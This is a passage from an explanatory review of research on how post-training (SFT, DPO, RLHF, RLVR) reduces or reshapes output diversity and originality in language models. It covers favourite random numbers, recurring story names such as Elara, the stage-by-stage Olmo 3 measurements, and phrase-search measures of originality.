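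Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) reached a similar view in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, after using examples and hints about wording to get base models to write answers very like those of their fine-tuned versions. Both results show that the base model can produce such answers, but if it needs a special prompt to do so, they aren't its typical answers to the original prompt.

### The same outline every time

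Researchers have to sample many complete answers to see what a model usually does. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base models and from versions trained with RLHF. They restricted the base models' sampling more tightly so that both sets of answers had a similar variety of short word sequences.

The RLHF answers still shared far more long passages than the base model's. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers, nearly twice as many as for the base model. A quarter of the RLHF answers shared a sequence of 25 words, about the length of a sentence. The two sets could have similar variety overall because the RLHF answers varied mainly in the text between the repeated passages.

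Li and colleagues then used software for comparing genetic sequences to line up the answers. When the question was about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the RLHF model's answers contained the same passages in the same order. The base model's answers had no common structure of this kind.

They suggest that an RLHF model settles on an implicit plan, or "blueprint", for the whole answer, then fills in the gaps. A model that picks every token partly at random can easily drift off course over a long answer, and returning to familiar passages makes the rest easier to predict. As evidence, they found that when the RLHF models processed their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. A simple predictor given the internal activations of Llama 2 7B also predicted upcoming tokens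 more accurately for the RLHF version.

The repetition is clear, but the evidence for a plan is weaker. The predictor looked only a few tokens ahead, and Li and colleagues say that it does better partly because RLHF text is more predictable. The same passages could recur without a plan if each one makes the next likely. For example, an answer that has just described Python will probably turn to JavaScript. A better test would be to alter an answer halfway through and check whether the model still returned to the later passages.

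The comparison also put the base models at a disadvantage, because they don't always answer the question and a mixture of different kinds of document will share fewer passages. Llama 2 Chat had gone through SFT before RLHF, so the comparison can't show which stage produced the shared outline.

### Favourite numbers

Random numbers allow a cleaner comparison because no number is a better answer than another. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions for a random whole number from 0 to 10. One fine-tuned version used only SFT, one added DPO, one also added reinforcement learning, and one was Meta's own chat version.

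The base model's most common answer was 7, by a modest margin. All four fine-tuned versions, each trained with a different recipe, favoured 7 much more strongly. Their answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, on a standard statistical measure. SFT alone had the smallest effect. This is the result we would expect if fine-tuning amplifies preferences the base model already has.

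But when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, fine-tuning changed the usual answer. The base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as truly random lists do, while every fine-tuned version's lists most often contained none. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to look random, so this change could have come from the example answers or from raters' preferences, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

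*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows how strong such defaults can become. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it switched to another default, picking 37 in 52% of calls.

When the options should have been equally common, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls. The collapse onto one answer was even stronger for uneven targets. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When the experimenters swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model therefore used the instruction only to decide which single answer to give.

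The same model could describe these distributions accurately when asked to write out the probabilities. The paper measures error as the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match, so always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives an error of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and 0.52 for repeated answers. The model could copy the percentages from the prompt in those tasks, but a harder test used 100 opinion-survey questions without giving the real results. The error was 0.22 when the model estimated how the public would answer and 0.46 when it played one respondent at a time. Its narrow answers were therefore not simply due to ignorance of the alternatives.

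In three families of open models, the base models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20 in repeated sampling, while their fine-tuned versions had errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. One of the fine-tuned models, from Mistral, was reportedly trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, so the error can increase without training on human preferences.

The experimenters also subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and added the difference to the base model in small steps. As they added more, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. A gradual rise is consistent with fine-tuning amplifying an answer the base model already gave, but the probability of an answer introduced by fine-tuning could also rise gradually.

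### Training a model to take one side

Post-training can also reverse a model's earlier preference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

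Early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models already chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. They did so even on subjects missing from the training questions and when the starting model had leaned the other way. In those cases, the training data set the default rather than the starting model's preference. One of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, wasn't strictly a base model because it had already gone through OpenAI's post-training.

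Further training also reduced what Dierking and colleagues call in-context steerability, the ability to take a particular perspective when the prompt asks for it. At first the models could argue either side on request, but later they increasingly picked the trained side regardless of which one the prompt asked for. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and faster when the KL penalty was weaker. When the models wrote answers in their own words, steerability lasted longer but eventually fell as well.

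Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most of them, the model could no longer tell which of the two answers matched the requested value. Brief training on that recognition task alone raised Llama 3.1's recognition and steerability from near zero to above 90%, while its default mostly stayed the same. The quick recovery suggests that the model still had the ability to give the other answer. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task.

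The experiment shows that a strong default and an inability to give other answers are separate problems, since the recognition training fixed one and barely changed the other. It doesn't show how much steerability current products have lost, because no real assistant goes through such one-sided training.

### Lighthouse keepers and Elena Vasquez

The best-known examples of default answers come from fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half featured a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

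The Allen Institute's model was the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think. Its training data is open, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. The table shows how often some of the words appear per million words of text.

| Word | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Stories written by Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
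| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |

"Elara" fits the idea that post-training data introduced the default and later training amplified it. The name is 90 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and about 60 times as common in the model's own stories as in post-training fiction. The evidence for "lighthouse" is much weaker, because the word is only about twice as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction. "Keeper" is less common in post-training fiction.

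Hamilton and Mimno found that 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, just under 4%, contain at least one of the 11 words. These stories aren't all about lighthouses, since the list also includes "baker" and "mayor". Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone can't explain why the model writes such stories so often. They speculate that later training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

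Even a weak preference among raters could be enough for preference training to have this effect. If a reference model writes stories with these words 4% of the time, the odds of such a story would have to rise about 180-fold for the share to reach 88%. Under the formula for the optimum, with β = 0.1, that requires a reward gap of only about 0.52, which means that raters prefer such stories about 63% of the time.

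The share of stories with these words rises across the post-training datasets, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But for DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. These pairs would push the model towards lighthouses only if the rejected stories contained fewer of them.

Another, simpler possibility is that the 4% figure greatly understates how often the data pair a bare request for "a story" with a lighthouse story. About three-quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and many of the stories in the full set are fan fiction. A bare request gives no reason to write fan fiction, so the model may draw mainly on the more generic stories, which feature lighthouses more often.

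Other evidence shows that models can retain the content of their post-training examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting models with only the formatting that marks the start of a user's message, which developers introduce in post-training. The models responded with text that closely matched post-training examples in meaning. This makes it plausible that a few thousand stories could shape a default, but it doesn't show that these particular stories did.

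Models from different developers favour different character names, which also points towards post-training. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, Gemini favoured Elias, GPT favoured Mara and Olmo favoured Elara. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for biographies of fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, so small differences between models would mean little, but the differences here are large.

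Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline of the name Elena Vasquez as a sign that Anthropic deliberately suppressed it. But a change in the training data could also have caused the decline, so the decline alone isn't enough to show suppression. Differences between developers don't rule out pretraining as the source either, since companies also pretrain on different text. Brzozowski and Chung mention an earlier analysis by Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in the descriptions of 26 science fiction books.

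A model's favourite character names can be replaced as easily as the number 42. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that when prompts banned a model's favourite names, it began repeating other names instead. Removing a favourite name therefore doesn't explain why the model concentrates on so few names.

Training data and post-training may also both affect how often models use em dashes, which some use far more than others. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that training data create the tendency and post-training determines its strength.

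Hamilton and Mimno report no stories from a base model, so their results don't show how often Olmo 3 wrote about lighthouses before post-training. Because Olmo 3's base model is public, researchers could give it an opening that leads naturally into a story, then repeat the test after SFT, DPO and RLVR. If lighthouses were already the base model's most common setting, amplification would be enough to explain them. If they first became common after SFT, they would likely have come from the example stories. If they dominated only after DPO, the likely source would be the preference pairs.

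## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

Researchers need versions of a model from before and after a stage of post-training to measure how much variety that stage removes. In 2022 hardly anyone outside the AI companies had both, which is partly why the first public dispute about mode collapse went wrong.

### The text-davinci dispute

Users of text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered in 2022, noticed that it kept giving nearly the same answers even at temperature 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci, an older base model, favoured 42 only slightly. When they asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no simple answer. They called this mode collapse and blamed RLHF, because they believed OpenAI had trained the model the same way as InstructGPT.

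They were wrong about the training. According to OpenAI's documentation of November 2022, text-davinci-002 had gone through SFT only. Its training examples were answers written by people and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

A follow-up test compared both models with code-davinci-002, the base model behind them. In that test, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the other two.

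Four prompts can't show that RLHF in general doesn't reduce variety, and the spread of a single random number is weak evidence about longer answers. Users of text-davinci-003 complained that it wrote cheerful rhyming verse even when they asked for something else. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. The wording leading up to the wedding could vary a good deal, so a measure of uncertainty about the next token might miss the repetition completely.

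Human preferences also shaped text-davinci-002, since raters had chosen many of the examples it was trained to imitate. Human taste can narrow a model's outputs through SFT as well as through reinforcement learning.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a proper comparison of the training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using about 64,000 human comparisons and a β of 0.05. For general instructions, they used models that another team had trained in a similar way. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and measured variety in wording, meaning and logic.

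With GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people, RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage grew as the test material became less like the training material. One test, for example, gave news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. However, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt. On some measures, even answers to different prompts became more alike, which suggests that the model uses a common style whatever the question.

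The loss was less general than that summary implies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that Kirk and colleagues found it in summarisation but saw no meaningful difference in instruction following. One possible reason is that the SFT model for instruction following was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF, so there may have been little variety left for RLHF to remove.

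The study also used the SFT model as its baseline, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. Later studies reached different conclusions about which stage removes the most variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues list other studies that attribute the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so their findings could all be correct for the cases they tested.

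### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from an April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues. They tested 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values.

Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers, with each answer represented as an arrow whose direction reflects its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for a prompt is

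semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine over all pairs of answers

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. If eight bear stories shared one plot and the other eight shared an unrelated one, 64 pairs would have a cosine of 0 and the other 56 a cosine of 1, so the score would be 0.53. If 15 stories shared a plot and one was unrelated, the score would be 0.125.

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, uses the same cosines. It would be 2 in the eight-and-eight case and about 1.26 in the fifteen-and-one case. Because both measures depend on the same arrows, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

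The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | single stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's used a broader set of sources, including several GPT models.

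For the model in the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Only 38% of the original diversity was left at that point, and further SFT on broader data raised it to 62%. SFT therefore lowered diversity in Think and raised it in Instruct, which is good evidence that the examples matter more than the method.

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, even as a share of what each had left (about 37% against about 11%). The largest losses were in summarizing news articles and predicting what a piece of code does. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's outputs were already so uniform that DPO had little diversity left to remove. That may be right, but the two models were also trained on different preference pairs, and the researchers never swapped them. DPO doesn't always reduce diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics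 problems, it raised Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level.

The outputs lose variety in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in distinct phrases may occur because the base model repeats itself within a story, as base models often do.

The sampling settings explain little of the loss. All versions used a temperature of 0.6, lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's semantic diversity was about 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the comparison slightly understates the loss.

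### What the reinforcement learning stage did

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage uses RLVR with no KL penalty, and its effect on diversity differed between the Think and Instruct models. It raised Think's diversity slightly on most tasks. In Instruct, it had its largest effect on GSM8K, where it removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The semantic diversity of correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so most of that drop can't be due to the model making fewer mistakes. The drop fits the earlier argument that, without a KL penalty, training can favour whichever correct answer is already most common.

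RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects variety, because a model that training has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. Most of the RL-Zero models didn't improve much, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

An RL-Zero model trained on code for longer is a better test. Its first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while its correct programs stayed nearly as varied in structure as the base model's (0.58 against 0.59). The base model's variety score is unreliable because that model solved so few problems, but the result at least shows that RLVR can bring large gains without a large loss of variety.

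The average also hides some losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the RL-Zero model with the most general training kept about half of the base model's semantic diversity, although the effective number of distinct answers fell only from 2.2 to 2.0.

These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback. The reinforcement learning stage used RLVR, and most of the DPO pairs were synthetic, meaning that models wrote the answers and often judged them. Human preferences may have had an indirect influence, because the models that wrote the SFT examples had already gone through post-training. The study does show that a model can lose most of its variety before any RLHF.

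### Does visible reasoning cause the loss?

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might push it towards the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning. They report that variety didn't recover, and conclude that the loss comes from what the model learned rather than from the format of its output.

Their results for individual tasks support this for mathematics, code and most other tasks, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the semantic diversity of Think's summaries roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks, and on Reddit posts it came close to the base model's level. The summaries also got much worse. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a GPT model preferred Think's summary to a reference summary 98% of the time when Think used reasoning, and 50% of the time when it didn't. Much of the added variety may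 therefore have come from bad summaries.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong, but losing this kind of variety does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

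On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.172 for variety among all answers and 0.135 among correct ones, while Think scored 0.051 and 0.050. Removing mistakes cannot explain the whole loss, because Think's correct answers were also much less varied than the base model's.

The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers varies by task. Karouzos and colleagues estimate it at 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. These estimates are rough. The scores for Think alone put the share at about 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP, although the order of the tasks stays the same.

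The two models' scores also cover different problems, because the measure includes a problem only if the model gives at least two correct answers to it. The base model's score therefore covers mainly problems that are easy for it, while Think's covers many harder ones. Comparing both models on the same problems would be fairer.

The uniformity of Think's correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think had less to gain because it was already right far more often, but 16 near-copies also provide little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model slightly less accurate, because that answer was often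 the misconception.

Counting only good answers can also favour fine-tuned models. Shypula and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs. A base model might produce 16 different stories, two of them worth reading, while a fine-tuned model produces 16 good stories with three plots between them. The base model is more varied if all the stories count, but the fine-tuned model has three good plots to the base model's two.

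### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Stories have no correct answer, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't separate good variety from bad in the same way. Across 500 writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones. For both Think and Instruct, the number was 2.6, about 63% lower. In pairwise comparisons, a GPT model chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

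Nearly all of this change came with SFT. After SFT alone, Think was down to 2.9 distinct stories and already won 97% of comparisons, while Instruct was down to 3.2 and won 93%. DPO and RLVR then reduced each model's variety a little more and slightly improved quality. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons, as one would expect when no reward concerned storytelling.

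The 63% figure probably overstates the loss of usable variety. Some of the base model's 16 outputs may have been writing exercises or other text instead of stories, which would raise its score without adding any plots. The win rate has a similar weakness, since a competent story easily beats a page of exercises. A stricter test would give the base model examples of stories first and count only the outputs that readers accepted as stories.

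The losses were even larger for questions where people's values differ. On PRISM, a collection of such questions, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or just inconsistency. A fall in variety also doesn't show which opinions have disappeared.

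### Compared with people and with other models

Language models can also be compared with people, who for some purposes are a better baseline than a base model. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu simulated groups of people with language models and compared them with real groups. They measured how much simulated individuals differed from one another, beyond the random variation in each individual's own answers. No model matched human diversity, and models with preference training were generally less diverse than models that had only learned to follow instructions from examples. This is closer to a test of human feedback than the Olmo study, though the models also differed in other aspects of their training.

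*NoveltyBench* (2025), a test built from prompts that have many good answers, also found that 20 leading models produced less variety than human writers. Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones. As in Murthy and colleagues' study, comparing finished models with people doesn't show which stage of training caused the gap.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, examined whether different models give users the same few ideas. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it found that post-trained models produce highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than users expect.

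The preferences of one company's raters can't explain why models from different companies produce similar outputs. Raters everywhere might share a taste for familiar text, but companies also pretrain on much of the same internet and sometimes fine-tune on each other's outputs. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers from GPT models and DeepSeek-R1. The similarity is also limited, since the names that models used most often for their characters differed between developers.

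People who write with these models can also produce less varied work. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

### Models that are too varied

The same paper, published in September 2026, challenges the idea that fine-tuning inevitably narrows a model. It measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If people wrote the four bear plots equally often, two stories would match 25% of the time. A model that wrote them with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 would repeat a plot 36.5% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives 1.46. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

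Imperfect learning can push the ratio either way. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but training is noisy, so half of all trained models give the first answer 70% of the time and the other half give the second answer 70% of the time. The average across models is still an even split, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two people, so each model is too uniform. Now suppose people favour one answer by 90% to 10% and every model learns a split of 70% to 30%. Answers from two people would match 82% of the time, but two answers from a model would match only 58% of the time, so the models are too varied.

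The paper also proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT on enough human answers should reduce the divergence, and the model's variety would then have to approach the human level.

To test this, the experimenters gave questions from three large opinion surveys to four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each prompt described a demographic group, and they compared the model's probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. Before any further training, three models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth model's typical ratio was close to 1.

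SFT on a small number of survey answers made the fourth model worse, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2. But after SFT on more than about 3,000 answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

Before SFT, the two Gemma models wrote less varied solutions to programming problems than humans did, while the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. SFT on human programs moved all four towards the human level of variety.

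The Qwen result is weaker evidence of excess variety than it looks. The human programs were all correct solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes, as it did for the Olmo base model.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers either. If people choose one opinion over its opposite by 90% to 10%, and the model gives that opinion only 10% of the time and the opposite 90% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1. Such a reversal is unlikely in the survey models because they had human answers to learn from, but it couldn't be detected from the ratio alone.

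These experiments used only SFT, so they don't show whether preference training can produce human levels of variety, but they help explain the Olmo results. SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples, whether these come from thousands of survey respondents or from two other models. Preference training optimizes for reward instead, so more data wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

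## Is the text of fine-tuned models more or less original?

A model could write a hundred different stories about bears and still have copied all of them. Researchers measure originality by searching a large collection of documents for word sequences from the model's output. Two studies that compared models this way before and after post-training reached opposite conclusions.

### How a phrase search works

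Language models can both copy and recombine text without RLHF. An early study by McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, tested GPT-2 and three other models, none of them post-trained. It used RAVEN, a set of checks that compares word sequences and grammatical structure with the training text. The models' text was much less novel than human writing in small-scale structure, such as the links between individual words, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. The models sometimes copied heavily, including passages of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself.

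For example, the sentence "The bear shared his sandwich with a very polite seal" contains six sequences of five words. Suppose only one of them, "shared his sandwich with a", also occurs in the collection. The other five are new, so the sentence's originality is 5/6, or 0.83, on the measure that Padmakumar and colleagues use.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead of sequences. Their measure, L-uniqueness, is the share of words that don't belong to any matching run of at least L words. At L = 5, half of the words in the bear sentence belong to a match, so its L-uniqueness is 0.5. At L = 6 there are no matches and it rises to 1. The Creativity Index adds these values over a range of lengths:

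Creativity Index = uniq(L) + uniq(L + 1) + uniq(L + 2) + …

For lengths of five to seven, the bear sentence scores 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. A sentence copied whole would score 0, and one with no matches would score 3.

Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. Their search program extends a phrase one word at a time until it no longer finds a match, then drops the first word and continues. If "shared his sandwich with a" is in the collection, "his sandwich with a" must be there too, so the program doesn't have to look it up. This keeps the number of lookups to at most twice the number of words. The program can also count close paraphrases as matches. When scoring published human writing, the researchers removed documents that copied or quoted it, because otherwise a famous novel would score zero.

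### Opposite verdicts on post-training

Lu and colleagues gave models the first sentence of a novel, poem or speech by a professional author or historical figure and had them continue it. The human writers scored 66% higher than the models on average. The gap was 31% for poetry, 52% for novels and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference to its score.

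They then used the novel-writing task to compare GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo models before and after what they call RLHF. The index fell by 30.1% on average when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted as well. They speculate that models learn a style of wording people prefer. If so, post-training reduces the originality of a model's phrasing more than that of its content. But the comparison covers all of post-training, including SFT, and OLMo's tuned version had gone through SFT and DPO rather than RLHF in the strict sense.

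A 30.1% fall means that the base models scored about 43% higher than the tuned ones. For comparison, *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*. Professional novelists scored 52% higher than the models in the main test, so base models may have scored nearly as high as the novelists on exact matches, although the two averages cover different sets of models. That would suggest that the index doesn't measure creativity as readers understand it.

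Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training increased originality. They compared OLMo-7B with OLMo-7B-Instruct, which had gone through SFT and DPO, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. They measured originality by searching the models' training data for word sequences from the outputs, and used GPT-4o to score quality. The table shows their results for five-word sequences, with the base model's score first in each pair. Novelty is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, computed for each output before averaging, so average novelty can be lower than both average originality and average quality.

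| Task | Originality | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.41 → 0.71 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.26 → 0.59 |
| Practical problems | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.56 |

The tuned model's lines of poetry were more novel than the reference lines in the dataset. But the reference lines came from poetry websites and Reddit, so some may well have been in OLMo's training data, which would make them less novel. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so those aren't a human baseline.

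Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they searched different collections of text. A stock phrase that is common online but missing from OLMo's training data would lower the Creativity Index without affecting their own score. But OLMo's training data also comes largely from the web, and neither team scored the same outputs against both collections.

The tasks may matter more. Lu and colleagues asked for several paragraphs of a novel, which a base model can write by continuing the text. Padmakumar and colleagues found by far the largest gain in originality on single lines of poetry, the task that most resembles the instructions used in post-training. On story endings, the task closest to novel writing, originality rose by only about 0.05. They also included five example answers in the base model's prompt. If the example lines of poetry led the model to imitate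 poetry from the web, they could have increased its matches with existing text.

The formulas can also rank the same two texts differently. Suppose one 100-word text contains a single copied run of nine words, and another contains seven separate copied runs of five words. The first has more new five-word sequences (91 out of 96, against 89), but it loses 0.45 points on the Creativity Index (0.09 at each length from five to nine), while the second loses 0.35.

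Both studies tested OLMo, so model choice alone can't explain their conflicting results. But the 30.1% is an average over three pairs of models, and the change for OLMo may have been smaller. Together, the studies give no reason to expect post-training to change the originality of phrasing in the same direction on every task.

### New phrases and creative ones

A phrase search misses new ideas expressed in common words, and it gives nonsense a high score. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by hiring 26 professional writers to read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages by AI models. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense alone, fitted their context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

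Expressions with rarer word sequences were more likely to be creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds. Even so, the writers did not rate about 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter as creative. But creative expressions were uncommon overall, and the writers marked only 7% of all expressions as original.

Measuring rarity also missed some creative expressions. About a quarter of those that at least one writer found creative were less rare than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words but foreshadows later events. By contrast, GPT-5 wrote "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very rare phrase that didn't fit its context.

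In passages by OLMo models, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, but in human passages rarity made no difference. Human authors seem able to use unusual wording and still make sense, at least in *New Yorker* fiction. The odds of a writer judging an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors, though each model contributed only five passages.

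Padmakumar and colleagues' quality score penalises nonsense only if the AI judge detects it. Saakyan and colleagues asked AI models to find the expressions that the writers had marked. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored about 41 for original expressions and about 14 for expressions that didn't fit. An AI judge may therefore miss many of the faults that make rare wording bad. However, Padmakumar and colleagues' quality scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53 to 0.62).

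This evidence limits what we can conclude from the Creativity Index result, although it doesn't compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. A 30% fall could reflect the loss of good original phrases, nonsense, or both.

### Hiding places and poems

West and Potts tested whether fine-tuned models are easier to predict, using the Llama 3.1 models from their random-number experiment. In one game, a model chose one of seven hiding places each round, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A model that chose evenly among the places would win about 86% of rounds and lose 14%, for a net score of 71. The largest base model scored 51. Its score fell to 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO, and −34 after RLVR, so SFT and DPO caused nearly all of the decline. The smaller models showed the same pattern, and the base models also did best at rock paper scissors.

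Unpredictable writing isn't necessarily good, so West and Potts also had people judge the models' poems. They took five short poems on each of four topics from the 70B base model and from two fine-tuned versions, Meta's own and one that had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR. People recruited online compared pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with a separate task for each.

A base-model poem won the originality contest for each of the four topics. The winning poem about coffee described caffeine acting on receptors in the brain, while the fine-tuned models wrote about aroma and morning. The fine-tuned models won all four contests for pleasantness and three of the four for overall preference. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

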